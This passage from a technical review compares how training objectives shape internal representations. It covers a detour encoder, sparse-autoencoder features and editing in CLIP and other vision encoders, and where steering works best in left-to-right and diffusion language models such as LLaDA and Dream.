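The ratios can be high even when the overall effect is small, because early layers hardly vary between seeds. In an invented example, a new seed changes each of the first eight layers by 1% and each of the other 14 by 77.5%, while the detour changes them by 20% and 77.5%. The ratio is then 20 in the first eight layers and 1 in the others, but the average change over all 22 layers is 49.7% for the new seed and 56.6% for the detour.

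Dividing by such small numbers also makes the ratios sensitive to small differences. If the seeds changed an early layer by 0.5% instead of 1%, its ratio would double. The control used only one pair of seeds and a fixed order of data, so it may understate how much runs vary by chance. The researchers did not probe the early layers for particular concepts, such as drug names, so it is unclear which concepts changed.

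The change lasted. After 1.5 billion tokens of renewed masked prediction, training on another 8 billion changed the overall divergence by only 0.6 points. Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute the effect to the denser training signal of next-token prediction. But switching to next-token prediction also changed the attention mask and the target, and they did not vary the three separately. Training with a causal mask while computing the loss at only 15% of positions would be one way to do so.

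They also tried the reverse with Gemma 3, a small decoder, which they trained on masked prediction and then returned to next-token prediction. A divergence of 26.3% remained, compared with 67.2% for the larger French encoder. Next-token prediction provides a training signal at every position, which might erase earlier changes more thoroughly, but the two models also differ in family and language. Each model also needs a seed control before these raw divergences can be compared.

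In the 2019 study by Voita and colleagues, the training objective clearly mattered more than the random seed. Those networks trained on different tasks throughout, whereas the detour encoder and the masked-only encoder share their starting weights and final objective, so they should differ much less.

### Necessary during training, but not localized afterwards

The early layers changed most relative to chance, but the improvement might have come from elsewhere. To test this, the researchers repeated the detour with some layers frozen, so that activations passed through them as usual but training could not change their weights.

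| Training | Average F1 on eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Detour, nothing frozen | 61.6% |
| Detour, layers 0 to 7 frozen during next-token prediction | 59.3% |
| Detour, layers 8 to 14 frozen during next-token prediction | 61.2% |
| Detour, layers 0 to 7 frozen during the return to masked prediction | 61.2% |
| Masked prediction throughout | 58.9% |

Freezing the early layers during next-token prediction removed most of the benefit, and the remaining lead over masked-only training was not statistically significant (p = 0.25). Freezing the middle layers reduced the benefit only slightly. So next-token prediction seems to help only if it can change the early layers. However, the researchers did not freeze layers 15 to 21, and changes there might also be necessary. They also did not freeze the early layers during masked-only training, so some of the loss could occur with either training objective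 because eight fixed layers make it harder to adapt to medical text.

If the early layers stored the benefit, copying them into the masked-only encoder should transfer it. The researchers tried this, then used linear probes on the frozen encoders to classify clinical cases.

| Parts copied from the detour encoder | F1 | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 0% |
| Layers 0 to 7 | 31.9% | −12% |
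| Layers 8 to 14 | 35.3% | 35% |
| Layers 15 to 21 | 32.4% | −6% |
| Attention in all layers | 33.9% | 15% |
| Feed-forward networks in all layers | 35.3% | 35% |
| The whole encoder | 39.9% | 100% |

Copying the early layers made the encoder slightly worse. Copying the middle layers, which did not need to change during the detour, helped the most but recovered only about a third of the gap.

The two experiments are compatible because layers adapt to one another during training, so the benefit depends on the match between layers and no group of layers provides it alone. Suppose that next-token prediction teaches an early layer to detect drug names and represent them along a new direction, which later layers then learn to use. Freezing the early layer removes the benefit because that layer never learns to detect the names. Copying only the trained early layer into another encoder does not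 help either, because the later layers there do not use the new direction and may depend on one that is now missing. Copying only the later layers fails because the other encoder's early layer does not represent drug names along the new direction.

Consistent with this account, copying the three groups of layers separately recovers a total of 17% of the gap, even though copying all three at once would reproduce the detour encoder except for its word embeddings. Exchanging layers between the two masked-only encoders would measure how much harm a mismatch does by itself. Probing may also exaggerate the harm, because the fine-tuning used in the freezing experiments could repair some of the mismatch.

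Leavitt and Morcos warned that a trained network can depend on a unit even if training could have succeeded without it. Here the early layers had to change during training, but after training they do not provide the benefit on their own. The layers an objective works through during training may therefore differ from the layers where researchers can later find or edit the result.

### Classifiers that do or do not model the text

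These experiments compare one kind of generative training with another. Kasa and colleagues included a discriminative network in their 2,835-run study of text classification. They measured each method's accuracy and how much noise it tolerates. The table shows the average share of words, across the datasets, that they could remove or replace at random before a twelve-layer model's score fell by 10%.

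| Method | Words removed | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Label classifier | 51.1% | 32.2% |
| Next-token prediction, label before the text | 37.8% | 28.9% |
| Next-token prediction, label after the text | 46.7% | 22.2% |
| Masked prediction | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| Text diffusion | 54.4% | 35.6% |

In each column, the methods most and least robust to noise are both generative, and the label classifier falls between them, so generative training does not consistently make a model more or less robust than discriminative training. Text diffusion probably does well because it learns from heavily corrupted text. On a dataset of film reviews, the label classifier's probabilities matched its accuracy well at every sample size, while those from masked prediction did so only with plenty of data.

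The models in the full paper differ in size and training length, although Kasa and colleagues write in a workshop version of the study that all the methods share one transformer design and vary only in objective and label placement. The label classifier and the masked model have about 110 million parameters, the next-token models 137 million and the diffusion model about 160 million. Enlarging the label classifier and the masked model to 160 million made no difference. But the masked model trained for 200 passes through the data and the label classifier for 30, so longer training may explain part of the masked model's lead on large datasets.

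Kasa and colleagues measured only the outputs of these networks. Their label classifier and masked model would suit a direct test of the richer-representations hypothesis, since both use the same bidirectional design and learn from the same texts. Linear probes at each layer could test for properties that the labels leave out, such as grammar, to show whether modelling the text makes more concepts readable. A fair test would train both models for the same number of passes through the data, with several seeds each.

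## Interpreting and steering contrastive encoders

Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to both contrastive image encoders, such as CLIP, and image generators. Both contain features that people can name, and editing those features has measurable effects. There is much less evidence that one training objective makes concepts clearer or easier to steer than the other, because scores for clarity and steerability depend heavily on the sparse autoencoder, where researchers make the edit, and how they observe its effect.

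### Where an edit shows

Editing an image generator changes the picture it produces, but editing CLIP changes only a vector, so the effect has to be measured using something outside the encoder. Researchers can test whether the edit raises the image's match with the caption "a photo of a cat", changes which pictures an image search returns, or changes how an attached language model describes the image. The results depend on the test as well as the encoder, so a feature for a rare bird may seem to do nothing if none of the test captions names that bird.

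*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) uses retrieval to test steering in an encoder that recognises individual animals. Adding a direction for one sex to an image's representation shifted its nearest neighbours towards that sex well before the representation broke down. The direction for age had to be added more strongly, and by the time it shifted the neighbours, the representation was already substantially damaged.

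Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, blur the line between the two kinds of steering by attaching a decoder that turns an encoder's patch representations back into a picture. To edit sparse feature $k$ at patch $p$, they compute

$$h_p' = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\, z_{p,k}\, w_k$$

where $h_p$ is the patch's representation, $z_{p,k}$ is the feature's activation there, and $w_k$ is the direction that the sparse autoencoder learned for it. A $\gamma$ of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the feature and 2 doubles it. The decoded pictures helped to distinguish features that activate on nearly identical images, such as one for the presence of a pattern and one for its density. An edit can therefore become visible in a discriminative encoder too, given a decoder. But the decoder learned to draw plausible images, so it may add details that the edit did not specify.

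### From colours to objects

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces how features build on one another as CLIP recognises particular objects. Early features respond to colours, textures and backgrounds, and later ones respond to object parts and whole objects. For a tennis ball, features in layers 0 to 3 respond to the background and the ball's texture, one in layer 6 responds to groups of round objects, and two in layers 7 and 8 respond to a ball.

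Object features thus appear around the middle of CLIP or a little later, as they do in many generators. CLIP and generators differ more in their later layers. Late layers in Image GPT seem to return to describing pixels, whereas those in CLIP still hold features for kinds of object, such as one for oscilloscopes in layer 10. This suits CLIP's loss, which compares whole images with captions. Park and colleagues found that object classes are easiest to read from a contrastive network's last layer. That is compatible with object features appearing earlier, since a feature for dogs can first appear in the middle of a network while later layers make dogs easier to separate from everything else.

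However, low-level information doesn't simply fade with depth. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) compares CLIP's features with recordings of brain activity and describes low-level information as shrinking in the middle layers, then returning near the output alongside high-level information. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) measures how often an image's nearest neighbours share its low-level visual properties. In Image GPT, this share peaked at 51% in the middle layer, so the layers where object classes are most readable still group images by low-level properties. DINOv2, which is not a generator, also stayed sensitive to these properties until its late layers.

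Discriminative networks also differ from one another in how their concepts connect across layers. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps how concepts in one layer feed concepts in others. The connections were densest among deep layers in CLIP and among shallow and middle layers in DINO, while a classifier trained on ImageNet labels had more connections between adjacent layers.

### Do some encoders have clearer concepts?

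In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoder features form sensible hierarchies. In a good hierarchy, a general "tennis" feature sits above "tennis racket" and is active whenever "tennis racket" is. They trained six types of sparse autoencoder on image encodings from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that accepts images. They linked features that tend to be active together and scored the links, for example on whether the parent feature is more general than the child.

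The results followed a similar pattern for all three encoders. The main weakness came from the sparse autoencoders, which learn to use few features at once. If the direction for "tennis racket" already contains what rackets share with other tennis images, the autoencoder can leave "tennis" off and use one fewer feature with little loss of accuracy in reconstruction, which is called absorption. Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form, in which "tennis" stays on but weakens as "tennis racket" strengthens.

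The type of sparse autoencoder made a large difference. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) introduced a type that learns to rebuild the same activation at several degrees of sparsity at once. On CLIP, it had 1,147 features at the third level or deeper, while no other type had more than about 80.

Similar hierarchy scores don't show that the encoders contain the same concepts. The scores also use image embeddings, not human judgement, to measure similarity. The Gemma-4 encodings represent single patches, while the other two represent whole images.

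Gu and colleagues measured something closer to human understanding. They gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model, evidence about what a feature responds to, then asked it which of two new images would activate the feature more, a task where chance accuracy is 50%.

| Evidence about the feature | Birds, DINOv3 | Birds, SigLIP 2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 59.8% | 74.1% | 71.1% |
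| Images with high and low activation | 73.0% | 67.9% | 76.9% | 73.5% |
| The same images plus decoded edits | 74.8% | 69.2% | 76.2% | 73.9% |

DINOv3's features were somewhat easier to explain than those of SigLIP 2, which learns from captions. The choice of evidence mattered more on the bird photographs, where example images scored 8 to 10 points higher than a text description. On another collection of birds, the two encoders scored almost the same when all the evidence was used, at 71.4% and 71.1%.

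### Pools, ponds and billiard tables

Even when hierarchy scores agree, the training objective can clearly affect particular concepts. Grandien and colleagues found a general feature in CLIP that covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, which look very different but are described with the word "pool" in English captions. CLIP's loss pulls each photograph towards its caption, so photographs whose captions share a word can end up close together. Training a network only to match two crops of the same photograph provides no comparable signal connecting billiard tables with water.

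A single feature is weak evidence, but a controlled comparison supports the same conclusion. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO with the same architecture, images and training setup, and the two reached similar accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP's representations captured object categories and written text, while DINO's responded more to colours and styles. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also describes CLIP features for the landmarks and sporting events of particular countries, and features that respond to a subject regardless of artistic style. It attributes both kinds to learning from language.

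CLIP and DINO are both discriminative, but CLIP learns to match each image to a caption, while DINO matches it to a second view of the same image. So the choice of what to match changes a network's concepts even when training remains discriminative.

### Building sparsity into CLIP

Interpretability can also change while the contrastive loss stays the same. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) changes only the last step of CLIP's encoders, so that they output 55,296 numbers instead of 768, with every negative value set to zero.

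This produces sparse vectors without any penalty on the number of active features. This is probably because two vectors without negative entries can't have a similarity below zero, and they reach zero only if they share no active features. To push an image away from the wrong captions, the network has to activate different features for the image than for those captions. In small trials, Qin and colleagues also tried to force sparsity with a penalty or a fixed limit. Both methods reduced the number of active features from the start of training and gave lower accuracy.

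| | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output features active | 100% | 0.66% |
| Average accuracy on six classification tests | 75.1% | 75.6% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| Right photograph ranked first for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% |
| Right caption ranked first for a photograph | 62.7% | 59.9% |

The sparse network classifies about as well as the ordinary one but is worse at matching photographs with captions. Qin and colleagues suspect this is because it concentrates on a photograph's main subject, while captions often mention several things.

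The measure of interpretability was clarity, the average similarity between images that activate the same feature. On ImageNet, a slightly sparser version of the network scored 0.559, while a sparse autoencoder trained on an existing CLIP model scored 0.519 and the baseline for the whole collection was 0.485. The autoencoder was trained on a smaller encoder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of training for sparsity. The new output layer also adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, which could account for some of the accuracy.

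Most of the features respond to both images and words, whereas earlier sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP's shared image-text space found mostly features that respond to only one. Researchers can therefore name a feature by looking up the words that activate it most. They can also track how a feature changes during training. One feature responded to footballers in general at first, and later to Lionel Messi specifically.

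### Editing CLIP's features

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured how many of CLIP's features have a specific effect. They set one feature to a very high value at every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. A feature's steerability is the sum of the squared changes, averaged over images. If the edit moves all the probability evenly onto $n$ new words, the score is about $1/n$, so a score above 0.1 means the effect falls on roughly ten words or fewer.

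In the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 features (11%) passed that threshold. About 100 of them moved almost all the probability to one word, as a "dragon" feature did. Many others had little effect or spread the probability over hundreds of words.

Sparse features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, and single neurons to about 50. Features reached more words because there are more of them. Joseph and colleagues tested a quarter of each, about 12,000 features but only 192 neurons, so the average neuron reached about six times as many words as the average feature.

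They also removed features to correct CLIP's mistakes. CLIP tends to use hair colour to judge whether a face is a man's or a woman's, and the background to judge whether a bird is a waterbird. Writing "tiger" across a photograph can make CLIP classify the subject as a tiger.

| What the removed features represent | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair (worst group) | 77.8% | 81.1% | 7 or 8 |
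| Land or water background (worst group) | 22.4% | 24.6% | 2 |
| Written words (best of three test sets) | 54% | 79% | Last |

The effect on hair colour is small. The reported percentages fit a worst group of 180 faces, which would make the gain six faces. Removing neurons chosen the same way never raised accuracy in either worst group by more than about one point, so sparse features seem to isolate these cues better. When the researchers allowed other groups to lose up to four points, the worst groups improved much more, to 86.7% for faces and 36.6% for birds. Removing features for written words worked best, although the gains on the other two test sets were only 4 and 6 points.

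Steering can also improve ordinary classification. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) raised CLIP's accuracy on three datasets by amplifying sparse features in its last layer. The gains were smaller in a larger CLIP model that was already more accurate.

### Reading an encoder through a language model

Features in a vision encoder are hard to label, but public collections already contain labels for many features in language models. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) used those labels for images. They froze an image encoder and a language model and trained only a linear map between them, which turns each image patch into a token the language model can process. Their loss also penalised image tokens that a sparse autoencoder trained on text could not reconstruct. They could then use features learned from text to describe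 and edit the contents of a photograph.

They counted how many different image tokens produce the strongest activations across the layers of the language model Gemma 2. They report this count as the number of active visual features per image, which averages about 5 for CLIP, 8 for I-JEPA (which predicts the representations of hidden patches), and 9 for DINOv2. They conclude that I-JEPA and DINOv2 activate more concepts, but several tokens can activate the same concept, and one token can activate many. A low count means that the same few tokens dominate in layer after layer, which describes the whole system rather than the number of concepts in CLIP.

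Counts of active features inside CLIP are far higher and vary widely. Joseph and colleagues found 300 to 700 active features for each image patch. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) counts 490 active concepts per image on average, with a median of 190. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), about 5% of 589,824 features are active for an image, or roughly 29,000 over 12 layers, but the researchers had set how many could be active at once. Joseph and colleagues also compare CLIP with the language model GPT-2, whose sparse autoencoders averaged only 20 to 50 active features per token. That comparison needs caution too, because the GPT-2 autoencoders came from another source and were trained on text.

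*Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) offers a possible reason for the few dominant tokens in CLIP. Some of CLIP's patch tokens have unusually large activations and seem to carry information about the whole image. Shifting the crop by one patch made these tokens appear in different places, even though most of the visible content stayed the same. Some sparse features also moved unpredictably and carried information about the whole scene, while others stayed attached to their part of the picture and carried fine spatial detail.

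The results of a location test fit this explanation. Kravets and colleagues checked, for example, whether the token that most strongly activates "cat" lies on the cat. They then tried to remove or replace an object by editing only the tokens covering it, and asked for a description of the picture. A second language model scored 100 descriptions for each type of edit, from 0 (the edit failed) to 2 (the edit worked and the description had no invented details).

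| Encoder | Correct location, smaller Gemma 2 | Correct location, larger Gemma 2 | Removal score, smaller | Replacement score, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 20% | 64% | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| I-JEPA | 70% | 72% | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| DINOv2 | 93% | 92% | 1.43 | 1.46 |

DINOv2 scored highest with every language model tested, but CLIP's location score more than tripled with the larger Gemma 2. The ranking also doesn't separate generative from discriminative training. DINOv2, which learns largely by matching views of the same image, came first, and CLIP, which matches images to captions, came last. I-JEPA, which fills in hidden content, was between them despite being the largest of the three encoders.

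CLIP's low scores are also partly due to the method. Kravets and colleagues tried the sparse autoencoder from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which works on CLIP's own activations. Editing every token with it gave a removal score of 1.06, but added invented details to the description in 84 of 100 cases. Concepts in CLIP can be edited, but confining the edit to one object is hard.

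Other experiments have changed a language model's answers by editing CLIP's features. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VisualScratchpad*, gave LLaVA-Next a drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. The model described a duck, although rabbit features were also active in the encoder. When the researchers removed the duck features and strengthened the rabbit ones, the model described a rabbit. This was one of three hand-picked cases. Qin and colleagues tested Sparse CLIP on 50,000 photographs, suppressing the features of the correct label and boosting those of another. Changing one or two features moved the answers towards the new label, but strong edits to many features often made the language model produce abnormally long responses.

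### A masked autoencoder

Steering results for masked autoencoders are rarer. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) steers VideoMAE, a 12-block network trained to restore hidden parts of videos. The researchers trained logistic-regression probes to separate physically possible videos from impossible ones, then added the resulting direction to the network's activations. At a strength of about 5, this raised the estimated probability that a video was impossible to 1.0, and reversing the direction lowered it to 0.0.

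These effects look much larger than those in CLIP, but they are changes in a quantity that is easier to move. VideoMAE has no output for "impossible", so the probability must come from a trained probe, and moving activations along a direction learned by a probe will raise such a probability almost by construction. Joseph and colleagues' edits had to pass through the rest of CLIP and change how well its output matched words. The edits to VideoMAE worked at block 5 and earlier but not later. If the probe reads block 5, later edits would necessarily fail because they cannot affect its input.

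Where researchers read a concept in a network can also favour one training objective. *Which Direction to Choose?* (2025) compares several internal vectors in DINO and MAE and finds that which ones separate classes best depends on the training objective and the task. Using a single method to find directions could therefore make one of the two networks look harder to steer than it is. For masked autoencoders, the decoder that researchers usually discard could provide a more demanding test. If the "impossible" direction recognisably changed the restored video, the edit would count as steering in the same sense as an edit to an image generator.

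## Large language models trained left to right and by diffusion

Most chatbots run on large transformers trained by next-token prediction. A few large language models were trained by diffusion instead, and write by replacing a row of mask symbols with words over many steps. In left-to-right models, layers around the middle generally give the most useful representations and are often the best place to steer the model, much as in next-pixel models. LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch, distributes computation across its layers differently. But Dream-7B, a diffusion model initialized from a left-to-right one, still resembles the original model, so a network's starting weights can matter as much as its later training objective.

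### Middle layers outperform the last

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared the layers of several language models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. They turned each layer's activations into an embedding, a single vector representing the whole text. Their models included Pythia and Llama 3, which are left-to-right transformers; BERT, which learned by predicting masked tokens; and Mamba, which predicts the next token using a running summary of the text instead of attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

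BERT showed this pattern too, so a weaker last layer is not peculiar to left-to-right training. The models differed more in how widely the tokens of a text spread out within each layer. Skean and colleagues measured this spread with an entropy, which in its simplest form is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the amount of the tokens' total squared length that lies along the $i$-th main direction. If all the tokens point the same way, $S$ is 0. If they spread equally over eight directions, it is $\log 8$. In Pythia, entropy dips sharply in the middle layers, and the dip is deeper in larger versions. In BERT, it stays high throughout.

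Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to left-to-right training, which they think causes a network to discard detail in its middle layers. They found the same dip, and a peak in accuracy at the middle layers, in AIM, an image transformer that predicts the next patch. In four image transformers with other objectives, including MAE and DINOv2, accuracy improved up to the last layer.

Some evidence counts against this simple explanation. Mamba also learns by next-token prediction, but its entropy curve is flatter than Pythia's, so architecture must contribute to the dip. The MAE result also conflicts with Alkin and colleagues' finding that accuracy in MAE's encoder peaks in the middle blocks, especially in larger versions.

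Entropy can also dip when a layer has discarded nothing. Suppose a text has ten tokens whose vectors are all perpendicular. If the vectors are equally long, $S$ is $\log 10$. If one is 100 times as long as the others, it accounts for 99.9% of the total squared length and $S$ falls almost to zero, although the other nine are as distinct as before. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) reports a few such extremely long outliers in all three language models it examined.

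### Concepts shared across languages

Embedding tasks show that middle layers are useful, but not which concepts they hold. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined individual features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. They trained a model, similar to a sparse autoencoder, that uses 30 million sparse features to imitate the computation of Haiku's feed-forward layers.

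To find features that do not depend on language, the researchers took the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese and recorded which features each version activated. For each layer, they measured the overlap between two versions' active features as intersection over union (IoU), the score used in network dissection. Unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages served as a baseline. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, particularly between languages with different scripts.

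Interventions supported this division of labour. When asked for the opposite of "small" in any of the three languages, the model activated antonym features in its middle layers. When the researchers suppressed these features and inserted synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym in the language of the request. The inserted features had to be about four times their normal strength to change the answer. Replacing a separate group of features in the first few layers changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

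The features are only partly shared. Of 27 features that the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were among the most influential in all three. English also acts as a kind of default, because many shared features have stronger direct connections to English words. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

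*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that languages share a representation space in the middle layers of models trained on different language mixtures, even when English dominated the mixture. This fits other researchers' account of Image GPT, in which early layers build a description and late layers turn it into output. But both studies concern left-to-right models, so they can't show whether diffusion or masked prediction would place the same concepts in different layers.

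### The best depth for steering

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, searched four chat models for the best steering layer, testing seven behaviours such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal. For each behaviour and layer, Raj computed the usual steering direction, a difference between average activations. Raj then added or subtracted this direction at each layer in turn and measured the change in the probability that the model would choose the answer matching the behaviour over one alternative. Raj made the final choice with a finer search over nine neighbouring layers and several steering strengths.

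| Model | Number of layers | Best layers, counting from 0 | Fraction of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 11 to 13 | 0.35 to 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12 to 16 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 13 to 15 | 0.42 to 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17 to 19 | 0.63 to 0.70 |

On new questions, the edits Raj selected moved the probability by about 12 percentage points on average, while random directions of the same length had almost no effect. However, the search used the same range of multipliers at every layer, even though the typical length of an activation changes with depth. A multiplier of 1 is therefore a stronger push in some layers than in others, and this may have influenced which layers performed best.

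Another of Raj's experiments avoids the problem by making every edit 20% as long as a typical activation in its layer. It measured how much the other behaviours changed when one was steered. Averaged over the four models, this side effect was at least twice as large at a depth of about 0.42 as at any other depth tested. Middle layers therefore do seem unusually sensitive to such edits, although a large side effect doesn't show that steering there controls the intended behaviour well.

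The best layers to steer also tend to be those where the behaviour is easiest to read. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, projected each training example onto the steering direction and calculated

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the projections for examples with (+) and without (−) the behaviour. They tried 22 layers in each of three models, including the recent Qwen3.5-9B. Steering at the layer with the highest $d'$ achieved a median of 83% of the improvement that a full search found, and choosing the best of the top three layers achieved 97%. The top three did about as well when the models wrote free text, with medians of 90% to 100% depending on how the researchers built the direction. The search began at layer 10, so it leaves open whether $d'$ would also identify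 useless early layers.

Most studies of single models find that steering works poorly at early layers. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model, *TopoSteer* (2026) reports that early edits left performance near its baseline, an edit at layer 15 improved it, and edits at some other layers made it worse. In Llama-3.3-70B, *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports better results at 41% of the depth than at 62.5%, perhaps because more of the network remained to process and correct the change. That study was about models that resist steering, and the researchers preferred layers where the resistance was easy to see, so their choice is weak evidence of where control is strongest.

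Steering that works when a model chooses between two answers may also not work when it writes freely. When Raj's models wrote freely, steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended, but steering hallucination in either direction raised it slightly.

### Steering left-to-right and diffusion models

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared steering in Qwen2.5 and in Dream-7B, which started from Qwen2.5's weights and was then trained further by diffusion. They trained sparse autoencoders with the same settings on six layers of each model. To steer, they added the direction of one feature and measured how much more the generated text expressed the feature's concept. Their overall score also rewards fluent text by adding 0.3 times the relative reduction in perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to a language model.

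| Layer (of 0 to 27) | Concept gain, Qwen2.5 | Concept gain, Dream | Overall score, Qwen2.5 | Overall score, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 27 | 0.03 | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.29 |

(The Dream columns are for an autoencoder trained on masked positions. One trained on visible positions also did best at layer 27.)

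Up to layer 14, the concept gains are about equal or slightly favour Qwen2.5. Dream's advantage comes from the deep layers, especially the last, where steering Qwen2.5 hardly works. This advantage may come from how the edit was applied rather than from the training objective. Qwen2.5 received the edit during a single left-to-right pass, while Dream received it at every position in each of 30 denoising steps, so the edit could influence a word many times before that word was final.

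The best depth for Qwen2.5 is also later here than in Raj's tests. Wang and colleagues skipped the layers between 14 and 23, so they could not have found a peak at layers 17 to 19. They also steered with single features and scored free text for a concept, while Raj used averaged directions and two-way choices about behaviour. A late feature may directly raise the probability of words about its concept, but a choice such as whether to flatter the user probably needs more layers of processing after the edit. No single depth is best for steering, even in one family of models.

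### LLaDA's early layers

Goel and colleagues compared the layers of three models. LLaDA-8B was trained by diffusion from the start, Qwen2.5-7B was trained left to right, and Dream-7B started from Qwen2.5 and was then trained by diffusion. For every token, they computed the cosine similarity between its vectors in neighbouring layers, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

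In LLaDA, similarity stays above 0.95 through layers 1 to 13, so each of these layers barely changes the direction of the representation. Later layers change it more, especially the last eight. Qwen2.5 and Dream have no such plateau, and Dream's profile closely follows Qwen2.5's. Neighbouring tokens also have similar vectors in LLaDA's early layers, whereas in Qwen2.5 and Dream the vectors change considerably from token to token at every depth.

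If a layer changes its input little, the model might work without it. The researchers tested this by skipping the layers with the highest similarity to their neighbours, never two in a row, and passing each vector on unchanged. The table shows how much of its original score each model kept on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Layers skipped | LLaDA, chat version | Qwen2.5, chat version | Dream, base version | Dream, chat version |
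|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 79% | 62% | 74% | 80% |
| 2 | 95% | 82% | 101% | 91% |
| 4 | 94% | 42% | 68% | 18% |
| 6 | 94% | 6% | 22% | 4% |

LLaDA has 32 layers and the others have 28, so skipping six removes a slightly smaller share of LLaDA. That can't explain such a large gap, since LLaDA kept 94% of its score with eight layers skipped. Averaged over GSM8K and three other tests of mathematics and programming, LLaDA kept 93% of its score with four layers skipped, Qwen2.5 kept 43%, and the two versions of Dream kept 65% and 29%.

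Goel and colleagues suggest that diffusion training partly restructured Dream and made it more tolerant of skipped layers, but this is true only of the base version. Dream's chat version, the fairer match for the chat version of Qwen2.5, did worse than that model with four layers skipped.

### Is the objective responsible?

Goel and colleagues conclude that diffusion training gives a network redundant early layers. Dream is a useful check because, like LLaDA, it generates text by diffusion with bidirectional attention. Yet Dream has no plateau and performs poorly when layers are skipped. Neither bidirectional attention at inference nor repeated denoising is therefore enough to explain LLaDA's results.

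But Dream was also trained with a diffusion objective, so the objective isn't sufficient either, at least when it follows left-to-right training. *Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli et al., 2026) reports that Dream's diffusion training covered 580 billion tokens of openly available text, while LLaDA's covered 2.3 trillion tokens of proprietary data. More diffusion training might have erased more of what Dream retained from left-to-right training. LLaDA and Qwen2.5 also differ in their data, number of layers and attention during training. LLaDA is the only diffusion model in the comparison trained from scratch, and another might have no plateau.

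The similarity scores are also weaker evidence about concepts than they appear. Each layer adds an update to the vector it receives. At a similarity of 0.95, a perpendicular update can still be a third as long as the vector. If twelve such updates each pointed in a new direction, the similarity between the first and last vectors would be $0.95^{12}$, or about 0.54. Small changes at each layer could therefore add up to a large one. Even a tiny update could add a concept that later layers use while barely affecting cosine similarity, which mostly reflects the directions with the largest values. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not capture how much information a representation contains.

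The skipping test is better evidence because it measures what the model can still do. However, one of its controls suggests that LLaDA also tolerates losing layers outside the plateau. When the researchers skipped six layers at random, LLaDA kept 77% of its GSM8K score, though on average fewer than half of those layers would be among the first 13. Qwen2.5 kept 6% when they skipped six layers chosen for their redundancy. LLaDA may therefore be more robust in general, whatever the cause.

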